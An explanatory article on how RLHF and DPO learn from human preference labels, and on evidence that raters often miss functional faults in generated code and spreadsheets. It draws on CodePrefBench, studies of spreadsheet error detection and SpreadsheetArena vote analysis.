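# Human preference data and the functional and structural requirements of generated code, tables and workbooks

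## What do preference labels record, and what must code, tables and workbooks satisfy?

Human preference data are records of people's choices between a language model's outputs. Usually a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and that mark is called a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to adjust the model so that it writes more of what people chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which predicts how raters would judge an output and expresses this as a single number. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labeled pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

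Developers first used these methods on language models for prose, such as summaries and chat. The same models now write programs, tables, database queries and spreadsheet workbooks. These are structured outputs, meaning they have a formal structure that other software must read or run. A program can read well but crash, and a workbook can look finished but contain an unreliable number. In *SpreadsheetArena*, a study of votes on generated workbooks, Kundurthy, Na and colleagues (2026) write that models for such tasks must meet functional, structural and domain-specific criteria "that naive preference data does not uniformly reward". One possible reason is that a preference label contains little information.

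### How raters produce a label

Preference labels came into deep learning through work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program's behaviour. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. The researchers stored each answer as the two clips and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the chosen clip or half on each for a tie. They left out pairs that contractors said they couldn't compare.

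Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a broad range of written requests, or prompts. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving between six and 36 pairs per ranking. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They also recorded other information about each answer, including a quality score from 1 to 7, whether it failed to follow the instruction, and whether it satisfied a constraint in the prompt. The formula that fits the reward model uses only the ranking, not these other fields.

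Other projects have raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Even then, the developers may keep only the direction. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, one early project used an eight-point scale but reduced the ratings to a binary signal for training. The training program then receives a prompt, a winner and a loser, without the rater's reason or any sign of whether the winner was good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

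Preference comparisons don't need a right answer, which suited the tasks the method's inventors had in mind. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train behaviour whose goal is "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify", such as a simulated robot's backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip or to steer the robot through one, but people can recognise one. The researchers also found that in some domains people could compare behaviours more easily than score them. Much writing is likewise easier to judge than to specify. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prints two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. There is no fact to look up, as there would be for a question about who is president, so a reader's choice is about the best evidence available. The method also suited the data of Ouyang and colleagues, in which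 open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering only about 18%.

### From labels to a trained model

To turn choices into a training signal, developers need a link between scores and choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one output. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two outputs, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ on prompt $x$. Then

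$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano and colleagues added a correction, assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people slip now and then however wide the gap is.

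The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. Call its score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Fitting it means choosing $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

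Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labels, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser of a pair, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. The loss falls as winners' scores rise relative to losers', regardless of why the raters chose them.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that preferences therefore determine the scores only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. The scale has no natural zero and no threshold above which a program works. This matters for structured outputs because comparing two broken programs produces a winner just as comparing two working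 ones does, and the loss does not distinguish the two cases.

In the second stage of RLHF, developers train the language model against these scores. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, writes output $y$ when given $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The objective is

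$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the model's outputs on prompts drawn from the data. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards outputs unlike any that the raters compared, where the scores are unreliable, or make it produce only a few high-scoring answers. Because the model generates text as discrete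 tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the average score, so they use reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt and any score function $r$, it equals

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_r\big] + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

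where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best model is $\pi_r$ itself. In words: take each output's starting probability, multiply by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and rescale. An output that the starting model would never write stays at zero.

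Suppose that the starting model writes two outputs equally often, and that 70 of 100 raters prefer the first. A reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the first output $\log(70/30) \approx 0.85$ points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model matches the raters' split and writes the first output 70 times for every 30 times it writes the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $(70/30)^{10}$, or nearly 4,800 to 1, so the model almost always writes the first output even though 30% of raters preferred the second.

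DPO reaches the same optimum by another route. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for $\pi_r$ around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is hopelessly expensive to compute, but it is the same for both outputs of a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. It cancels. What remains, with the model being trained in place of $\pi_r$, is the score

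$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Putting $s_\theta$ into the reward-model loss in place of $r_\phi$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The other symbols are as before. Since $s_\theta$ comes from the language model's own probabilities, the language model also serves as the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but both start from records of a prompt, a winner and a loser.

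### What structured outputs have to get right

A poem has to please its reader. Code, tables and workbooks have to do that and meet demands of at least three other sorts.

Functional requirements are that the output computes the right answer and still does so when its inputs change. A function that returns the median of a list may be right for lists of odd length and wrong for even ones, where the median is the average of the two middle values. In a table of sales by region, the total must equal the sum of the underlying records. In a workbook, a change to one input must update every formula that depends on it, often across several sheets, which is much harder than getting one cell right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test on business workbooks, found that models edit single cells with moderate success but struggle to keep cells consistent with one another in multi-step tasks.

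Structural requirements concern the form of the output, which must parse, fit its schema (a formal description of the permitted fields and types) and contain the required rows, columns, sheets and links. A Python file fails if it has an unclosed bracket, or if it defines `get_median` when the rest of the program calls `median`. A table fails if one row has five cells under six headings. Kundurthy and colleagues had models write each workbook as a text file in JSON, a common data format, which had to follow a schema for sheets, cells and styles. They also told the models that every sheet and cell mentioned in a formula must exist in the file.

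Domain conventions are rules of practice in a field that software does not enforce. Python programmers write function names in lower case with underscores, though Python accepts other names. Accountants often put negative amounts in brackets in their tables. A widespread convention in financial workbooks is to use blue type for typed inputs, black for formulas and green for links to other sheets. Another is to avoid hardcoding numbers in formulas. Kundurthy and colleagues give the example `=B6*0.2`, which calculates correctly and responds to cell B6, but a user who wants to change the 20% rate has to find it first.

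Conventions also differ between rule books. ICAEW's *Financial Modelling Code* (2024), from a British body of chartered accountants, recommends marking input cells with a fill colour or a border, not by font colour alone. *The FAST Standard* (2019), from the FAST Standard Organisation, reserves blue type for values brought in from another sheet and red for values that other sheets use. It attaches no "philosophical importance" to these colours and recommends them because modellers read each other's work faster when everyone uses the same ones. A blue number that follows one firm's convention may therefore mislead readers at another. The FAST Standard also does not require sheets of workings to look "pretty", so a plain sheet may be professional.

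An automatic check is a program that decides whether an output meets a requirement. Such checks can cover structural requirements almost completely, because a parser or schema validator gives a definite yes or no once someone has written down what the output must contain. Functional requirements take more preparation. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, which someone has to supply. The choice of inputs also matters, since a test that tries only lists of odd length will pass the faulty median function. Workbooks are harder to check because people keep changing them after delivery. Tests of generated code commonly run it once, which Kundurthy and colleagues consider insufficient for a workbook. A better check changes an input, recalculates the workbook and examines which values changed.

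Conventions are the hardest of the three for software to check, though some are easy. A short program can compare the colour of every cell with a stated rule. It is much harder to write one that determines whether labels are clear or whether a stranger could follow the logic. ICAEW warns that its code of practice is "not intended to be a tick-box compliance tool".

Where automatic checks exist, developers can use them directly in reinforcement learning. This method, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces a reward model's score with the result of a check, so training raises the probability of outputs that pass. Raters don't need to compare outputs, but the method rewards only what somebody has written a check for.

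### Two pricing workbooks

An invented example, loosely based on a prompt from Kundurthy and colleagues, combines the requirements. A user asks for a workbook that shows how the price of a software subscription affects monthly profit. The business has 1,000 customers, keeps 85% of revenue after direct costs and pays $40,000 a month in fixed costs. At a price of $50, the monthly profit is $50 × 1,000 × 0.85 − $40,000 = $2,500.

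Two versions come back, and both show a profit of $2,500. Version P has black type and no shading or notes. Its four inputs are in cells B2 to B5, and its profit cell contains the formula `=B2*B3*B4-B5`. Version Q has a shaded heading, blue type for the inputs and a short note beside each assumption. Its profit cell contains the typed number 2500, in black.

When the user lowers the price to $45, Version P recalculates and shows a loss of $1,750, but Version Q still shows a profit of $2,500.

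| Requirement | Version P | Version Q |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: profit is right at a price of $50 | Met | Met |
| Functional: profit is right after the price changes | Met | Not met |
| Structural: the file opens and has the requested rows | Met | Met |
| Structural: the profit cell is linked to the price | Met | Not met |
| Convention: colour marks the inputs | Not met | Met |
| Convention: calculated figures come from formulas | Met | Not met |

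The table lists the missing link as both a structural and a functional fault. A structural check catches it only if someone listed that link among the required parts. A check that only opens the file and looks for the rows would pass both versions. Under the convention of blue for typed numbers and black for formulas, the black 2500 in Q wrongly indicates a formula, so a reader who knows the convention has more reason to trust the figure than one who does not. Kundurthy and colleagues class faults of this kind as integrity failures, in which the workbook looks plausible but its outputs do not respond to its inputs.

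Suppose a rater picks Q. They may have found it easier to read and never clicked on the profit cell. They may have seen the typed number but valued the notes more, perhaps because they wanted a single figure for a slide and didn't plan to change the price. They may also have picked Q by mistake. The record is the same in each case, with Q as the winner and P as the loser. A choice of P is no clearer, since one rater may pick it for the formula and another because they dislike shading.

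Suppose a working formula adds $a$ points to a rater's score, colour and notes add $b$ points, and nothing else counts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing Q is then $\sigma(b - a)$. Even if a thousand raters compared this one pair, we could estimate only the difference $b - a$. If they split 70 to 30 for Q, the difference is about 0.85. That fits raters who give the formula no weight ($a = 0$, $b = 0.85$) as well as raters who value it highly but value presentation more ($a = 3$, $b = 3.85$). Training on the pair favours Q equally in both cases.

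We could separate the two by comparing Q with a third workbook that has Q's colours and notes but P's formula. Presentation would be identical, so a consistent preference for the third workbook would show that $a$ is positive. But at a price of $50, the two workbooks look the same on screen, and the rater would have to click on the profit cell or change the price to find the difference.

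## Can people tell whether generated code or a spreadsheet works?

Raters can use preference labels to reward working code only if they can tell which code works. The same is true of spreadsheets, where a wrong number looks like any other. Researchers have tested this ability, usually by giving people programs or spreadsheets with known faults and counting how many of the faults they noticed.

### Choosing the better of two programs

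The most direct test for code is CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of short programs introduced in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers already knew which program was better in most pairs, so they could mark a developer's choice right or wrong.

Liu and colleagues built 660 pairs in which only one program is correct. They took programming problems that come with large sets of tests, and paired a human-written solution with a model's solution that had failed a test. In another 352 pairs both programs are correct, and the better one needs fewer processor instructions. In 207 pairs the difference is security. For these, the researchers started with vulnerable code found by a static analyser, which searches code for risky patterns without running it. GPT-4o rewrote the code, and they ran the analyser again to confirm that the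 problem was gone. They left out pairs with no clear winner. By default they also removed comments, which should not affect the answer.

Eighteen developers labelled the pairs, with three developers assigned to each pair. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. Their majority verdict scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Guessing would score 50%, so the developers seem to judge security only a little better than chance.

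Most of that low score comes from ties. Developers could call two programs equal, and Liu and colleagues counted each tie as half a right answer, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. On security the developers called 73.9% of pairs equal, and those ties supplied 37 of the 59.7 points. Liu and colleagues print the ties' contribution beside each score, so the full breakdown follows by subtraction:

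| Pairs testing | Chose the better program | Called it a tie | Chose the worse program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

When the developers chose one option over the other, they were right about 93% of the time on correctness, 78% on efficiency and 87% on security. They mostly saw no difference in security, but they often mistook the less efficient option for the more efficient one. A lab can discard ties from its training data but can't tell which choices are wrong. If raters must pick a winner, those who see no difference in security have to decide on some other ground, perhaps layout or length, which the label doesn't record.

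Asking raters how sure they were would not have helped much, because the developers did not report low confidence in any of their ratings on the three sets.

Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, so three opinions took 23.4 minutes. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.10 per pair using California's minimum wage, but experienced developers usually earn far more. At the same rate, 50,000 pairs would take 19,500 hours and cost about $305,000.

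Even so, ordinary preference data may be less accurate than 84.9%. The programs were short and every pair had a clear answer. The correct program always came from a person and the faulty one from a model, so style may have revealed some of the answers. Liu and colleagues also asked developers which program they would use in pairs without a known answer. Only 145 of the 309 problems yielded a pair on which the three developers' choices didn't conflict.

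### How models compare

In 2024, people were still well ahead of models at judging correctness. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 68.9%, and several small models did no better than chance. Models beat people on efficiency, where the best scored 81.2%, and on security, where one reached 99.5%. Some of the security pairs depend on a fact that models can recall but many programmers don't know, such as that the older hash function SHA-1 is less secure than its successor, SHA-256.

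Humans probably no longer judge correctness better than models do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six small current models on short Python and Java programs, many of them from the problem collections that CodePrefBench uses. When asked only for a verdict, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of faulty ones. They judged programs one at a time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the developers' 84.9%. But if the two kinds of error are independent, such a model would judge both programs in a pair correctly about 95% of the time.

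Farrag also found that the labels that mark programs as correct or incorrect can be wrong. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring. This fell to 5.9% after disputed labels were checked against the written requirements. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit against stronger tests. Errors in CodePrefBench's tests may therefore account for some of the developers' apparent mistakes.

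In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 code comparisons in eight programming languages and found that they had limited skill at judging anything beyond functional correctness. Skill at finding bugs also does not necessarily make a model good at predicting what developers will choose. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), 13 model judges predicted developers' choices less accurately than other people did. This may be because developers' choices depend on much besides bugs.

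### Searching a spreadsheet for errors

The evidence on spreadsheets is older and comes mainly from inspection experiments, in which people search a sheet for errors, often ones that the researchers planted. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes two of these experiments. In one that Raymond Panko ran in 1999, people working alone found 63% of the errors. They then met in teams of three to pool their results and look for more, and the teams found 83%. In an earlier experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, individuals found 56%. Accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than beginners.

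In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) found that more experienced people corrected more errors in less time. They gave 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students a three-sheet workbook with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors in an average of 28 minutes, and the students corrected 58% in an average of 36 minutes. Bishop and McDaid also combined individual students' results to calculate what groups of three would have corrected, and got 81%.

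Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 44 income forecasts that students had built, which contained 97 natural errors. Other students, each checking one forecast, found 56% of the errors. That is close to the results with planted errors, so planting doesn't seem to have distorted the overall detection rate much.

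Groups find more errors than individuals, but the gain is smaller than one might expect. If three people each found 63% of errors independently, together they would find 95%. Panko's teams found 83%, which suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Majority voting on labels is weaker than team inspection. A team member who notices a faulty cell can point to it and convince the others. Raters who work separately can't do this, so two of them may outvote the only one who noticed the fault.

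These inspectors also knew they were looking for errors. A rater who is only asked which workbook is better has less reason to read the formulas, and would probably find fewer errors. Many people check a spreadsheet by glancing at whether the numbers look reasonable. Panko found no evidence that this substantially reduces errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones.

### When the formula runs but people still disagree

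Some disagreements are about what counts as correct. Singha, Boateng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, had GPT-4o invent examples of broken formulas, each with a small table, a user's request, a formula that produced an error message and a corrected formula. A calculation engine confirmed that the first formula failed and the second ran. Two members of the team then judged, for 24 examples, whether the correction did what the user wanted and whether the situation was realistic.

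Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If each annotator accepted half of the examples, a kappa of 0.60 would mean that they agreed on 80% of them. With only 24 examples, this estimate is rough, and under the same assumption the true kappa could easily be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

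The two annotators often disagreed about what makes an Excel table plausible. In one table, a formula did arithmetic on a cell that contained text. One annotator thought a user might well have made that typing error, and the other thought the table was unrealistic. Each annotator agreed less with a model judge (0.42) than with the other annotator. The model accepted a table with the word "Three" in a column of unit prices because the formulas were logically consistent, but both annotators rejected it. Running the formulas could not have settled either case. Ordinary raters could disagree more, since these annotators knew the task well.

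### Do people choose what helps them?

Raters might miss individual bugs and still prefer the model that helps them most. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The RealHumanEval* by measuring programmers' work as well as their choices. They gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could in an online editor, where they could run and test their code. Some had no AI help, and the others had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers measured preference by how often people accepted a suggested completion or copied code from a chat reply.

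People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the larger of two CodeLlama models took 64 seconds less, while those with the smaller one took 10 seconds more. Yet people accepted only 5% of the larger model's completions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's, and rated the larger model less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2. In their comments on its completions, 54% complained that it lacked context, for example because it suggested code in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller model. But the larger model's accepted completions were more likely to remain in people's code.

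Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but the evidence is thin. The 64-second saving and the gap between 5% and 9% could both be due to chance (p = 0.12 and p = 0.19), and the study covered only a few models. GPT-3.5 saved the most time, 78 seconds, and also had the highest acceptance rate, 15%. The experiment is better evidence that preference and performance can diverge than that they usually do. Accepting a suggestion while working also differs from comparing two finished programs.

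In *SWE-IF*, first released as *Vibe Checker*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for what does predict people's choices. They compiled 30 instructions about how to write code, such as keeping lines to a maximum length or using a particular format for documentation, and wrote a program to check compliance with each one. They gave 31 models 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and measured how often the code passed its tests and how often it followed an added instruction. They compared the results with the models' coding ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The ratings were based on more than 800,000 votes.

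The researchers combined the two measures into a single score,

$$\alpha\,\text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Func},$$

where IF is the rate of following instructions, Func is the rate of passing tests, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. On practical tasks, the score matched the ratings best with a weight of 0.4 on instructions, or 0.7 if only the order of the models counted. Instruction following alone predicted that order better than tests alone did. On contest problems, tests were the better single predictor.

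Part of this result follows from the method, because $\alpha$ can be 0 or 1 and so the best mixture can never do worse than either measure alone. A small improvement is also easy to find with at most 31 models. The comparison uses models' overall ratings, so it can't show why anyone cast a particular vote, and a model that follows instructions well may have other qualities that voters like. Still, tests alone seem to leave out something that voters reward. Zhong and colleagues point to similar evidence from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggestions as they work. Models' rankings there had weak or even negative correlations with popular tests of correctness.

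The two qualities can also conflict. When Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to a task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by about 6% on average, though none of the instructions changed what the program was supposed to do.

### Which faults people miss, and what time and tools change

The developers in CodePrefBench sometimes missed small details. In one task, the program had to count lower-case letters with odd character codes. All three developers overlooked the word "lower-case" and got the answer wrong, but all the models that Liu and colleagues show for this task noticed it. In another task, one of the two programs failed only when the input was zero, and the developers couldn't tell the two apart.

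Which errors people catch in a spreadsheet depends a lot on what they think they should look for. Professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study corrected 85% of entries that broke a stated company rule and 79% of formula errors, but only 17% of clerical errors such as misspellings, which most of them thought irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with almost the same spreadsheet, the researchers warned students about clerical errors, and the students found 66% of them.

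People may miss a fault even when they look directly at it. One of Bishop and McDaid's formulas compared spending with a limit of 7,000, although the instructions on the sheet gave 70,000. Nearly all of the professionals checked the cell exactly twice, but only 38% corrected it. Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Again 38% repaired it, but a further 46% noticed the error and repaired it wrongly. A rater choosing between two workbooks only has to notice a fault, not repair it, and most of the professionals noticed this one.

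The hardest errors to see are those in which the spreadsheet's author had the wrong calculation in mind, which Aurigemma and Panko call planning errors. These made up 84% of the errors in the students' forecasts. People found 48% of them, compared with 69% of the slips made when entering the right calculation. A mistyped formula often looks odd, but when the author forgets a cost, nothing on the sheet shows that it is missing.

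More time seems to help people find errors. Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells people selected for longer than 0.3 seconds, and this coverage accounted for 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. Diligence may partly explain the link, since careful people may both open more cells and think harder about each. But *Thinking is Bad* (2008), another paper by Panko, reports that detection falls when inspectors work faster. The standard method for inspecting programs therefore limits a session to about 100 statements and two hours.

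Error-checking software gave mixed results. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two such tools, including the one built into Excel, on the forecasts. Out of 970 chances to flag a genuine error, the students counted five useful flags. The tools did better in an experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, but tended to catch different faults from people. They caught 82% of numbers stored as text, which only 15% of people noticed. People were much better at spotting a missing variable, by 58% to 18%. In a third study, of 50 spreadsheets from real organisations, tools found about four-fifths of all recorded errors, but nobody knows how many errors both the tools and the inspectors missed.

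Raters can also run the output, as *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets them do with code before they vote. Panko doubts that trying out inputs works well for spreadsheets, because the tester has to know the right answer and can often get it only by building another spreadsheet. But some faults are visible without knowing the right answer. In the pricing example above, a rater who lowers the price and sees the profit stay at $2,500 can tell that the workbook is broken.

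## What do votes on generated workbooks reward?

Because people overlook many spreadsheet errors, their votes on workbooks may depend largely on other qualities. Kundurthy and colleagues collected 4,357 votes through SpreadsheetArena, a public website where visitors compare workbooks from 16 language models. They then measured what the winning workbooks had in common and asked finance professionals to rate some of the same files.

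### How the arena collects votes

A visitor describes a workbook, and the site shows pairs of versions without naming the models that wrote them. For each pair, the visitor can prefer one version, call a tie or say that both are bad. Requests include a weekly calorie tracker, a playable game of checkers and a model of a leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money. In a workshop abstract, Kundurthy and colleagues note that finance requests are especially common, so results for the whole arena lean towards finance.

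Each model wrote its workbook in a single pass, as a JSON file. Unlike newer spreadsheet agents, it could not open the result, recalculate it or fix a mistake. For most models, the provider's software forced the file to follow the schema, while Anthropic's models received the schema as part of their instructions. If either file in a pair was still invalid, the site discarded the pair before anyone voted. The votes therefore don't measure whether a model meets the most basic structural requirement, which is to write a valid file. A model that often wrote invalid files would lose no votes for it, and a developer who trained on the votes would have no examples of such files losing.

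### Adding features to the Bradley-Terry model

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model of these votes gives each language model one score and predicts the winner from the difference. It shows which models people prefer, but not why. Kundurthy and colleagues therefore wrote a program that measures 29 features of a workbook, such as the share of cells that contain text, the number of columns and the share of formulas that fail. They added these features to the formula, which we can write as

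$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(u_{m(a)} - u_{m(b)} + \sum_{k=1}^{29} c_k\,(x_{ak} - x_{bk})\Big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two workbooks for the same request, $m(a)$ is the language model that wrote $a$, and $u_{m(a)}$ is that model's strength. The number $x_{ak}$ is the value of feature $k$ in workbook $a$, and $c_k$ is that feature's coefficient, which is estimated from the votes. The expression in the large brackets is the log-odds that $a$ wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing, so a value of zero means a 50% chance. If $c_k$ is positive and two workbooks come from equally strong models and match on the other 28 features, the workbook with the higher value of feature $k$ tends to win.

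Kundurthy and colleagues describe the feature values as averages for each model, but they presumably used the values for individual workbooks. A model's average would be the same in every contest, so the formula could not separate a feature's effect from the model's strength.

Adjusting for the features brings the models' Elo scores closer together. GPT-4o is fixed at 1000, and on the usual Elo scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Before the adjustment, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 1550 points, so it should beat GPT-4o about 24 times for every loss. After the adjustment it still came first, but with 1333 points, or odds of about 7 to 1. At the other end of the ranking, Qwen3 30B rose from 692 to 849. Much of the gap between strong and weak models is therefore associated with features that a program can count. The order hardly changed, though, and no model moved more than two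 places.

### What winning workbooks had in common

Sixteen of the 29 features had a statistically significant association with winning (p < 0.05), compared with the one or two expected by chance alone. The table lists some of the features that Kundurthy and colleagues measured as shares. The last column shows what each coefficient implies if the feature's share rises by 10 percentage points in a workbook that would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning.

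| Feature | Coefficient | p | Chance of winning after a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that contain text | +1.56 | <0.001 | 53.9% |
| Cells with a coloured background | +1.15 | <0.001 | 52.9% |
| Cells that contain numbers | +1.02 | 0.002 | 52.5% |
| Cells with a number format, such as currency | +0.66 | <0.001 | 51.6% |
| Cells that contain formulas | +0.71 | 0.10 | 51.8% |
| Formulas that include a typed constant | +0.11 | 0.55 | 50.3% |
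| Formulas that fail | −1.34 | <0.001 | 46.7% |

Voters penalised broken formulas, but not by much. Suppose two workbooks each have 40 formulas and 200 cells, and four formulas fail in the first workbook and none in the second. The first has an error rate 10 points higher, which lowers its log-odds of winning by 1.34 × 0.10 = 0.134. It could offset that with a coloured background on 23 more cells, or about 12% of the sheet (0.134 ÷ 1.15). The model also gives a workbook in which every formula fails a 21% chance of beating an otherwise identical one in which they all work, but that estimate is unreliable because few pairs can have looked like that. The model treats all failures alike, though a broken total matters more than a broken footnote.

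The error rate is also a narrow measure of correctness. A program with no correct answers to check against can count formulas that return an error such as #REF!, but it can't detect a plausible wrong number. So the penalty applies to faults that a voter can see at a glance. In the pricing example from the first section, Version Q had a typed profit figure that never changed, but its error rate would be zero, and its shading and notes would count in its favour.

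More elaborate formulas brought no clear benefit. The numbers of lookup functions, which fetch a value from another table, and conditional functions, which choose between results, had no significant association with winning (p = 0.73 and 0.28). Workbooks that used a wider variety of functions did slightly worse. The result for typed constants matters most, because a constant inside a formula is the standard example of bad practice in finance. That result was not significant either, but the data are fairly informative. The coefficient and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to +0.48. At the lower end, a workbook with a constant in every formula would win 44% of the time against one with none, so if voters penalize this practice at all, they do so weakly. However, the measure is crude, since it presumably also counts harmless constants, such as the 12 in a formula that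 turns a monthly figure into an annual one.

Voters also preferred wide sheets to tall ones and disliked side-by-side tables and blank rows. Kundurthy and colleagues compare the overall pattern with chat, where people tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers.

### Associations and causes

These coefficients don't show that colouring a cell wins votes. A carefully coloured workbook may also have more careful calculations, and voters may be responding to those. The strength terms in the formula adjust for average differences between models, but not for differences between workbooks by the same model. The features also overlap. A workbook with a larger share of text cells must have a smaller share of other cells, so voters rarely compared workbooks that differed in only one feature. To isolate the effect of colour, researchers would have to show people two copies of one workbook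 that differ only in colour.

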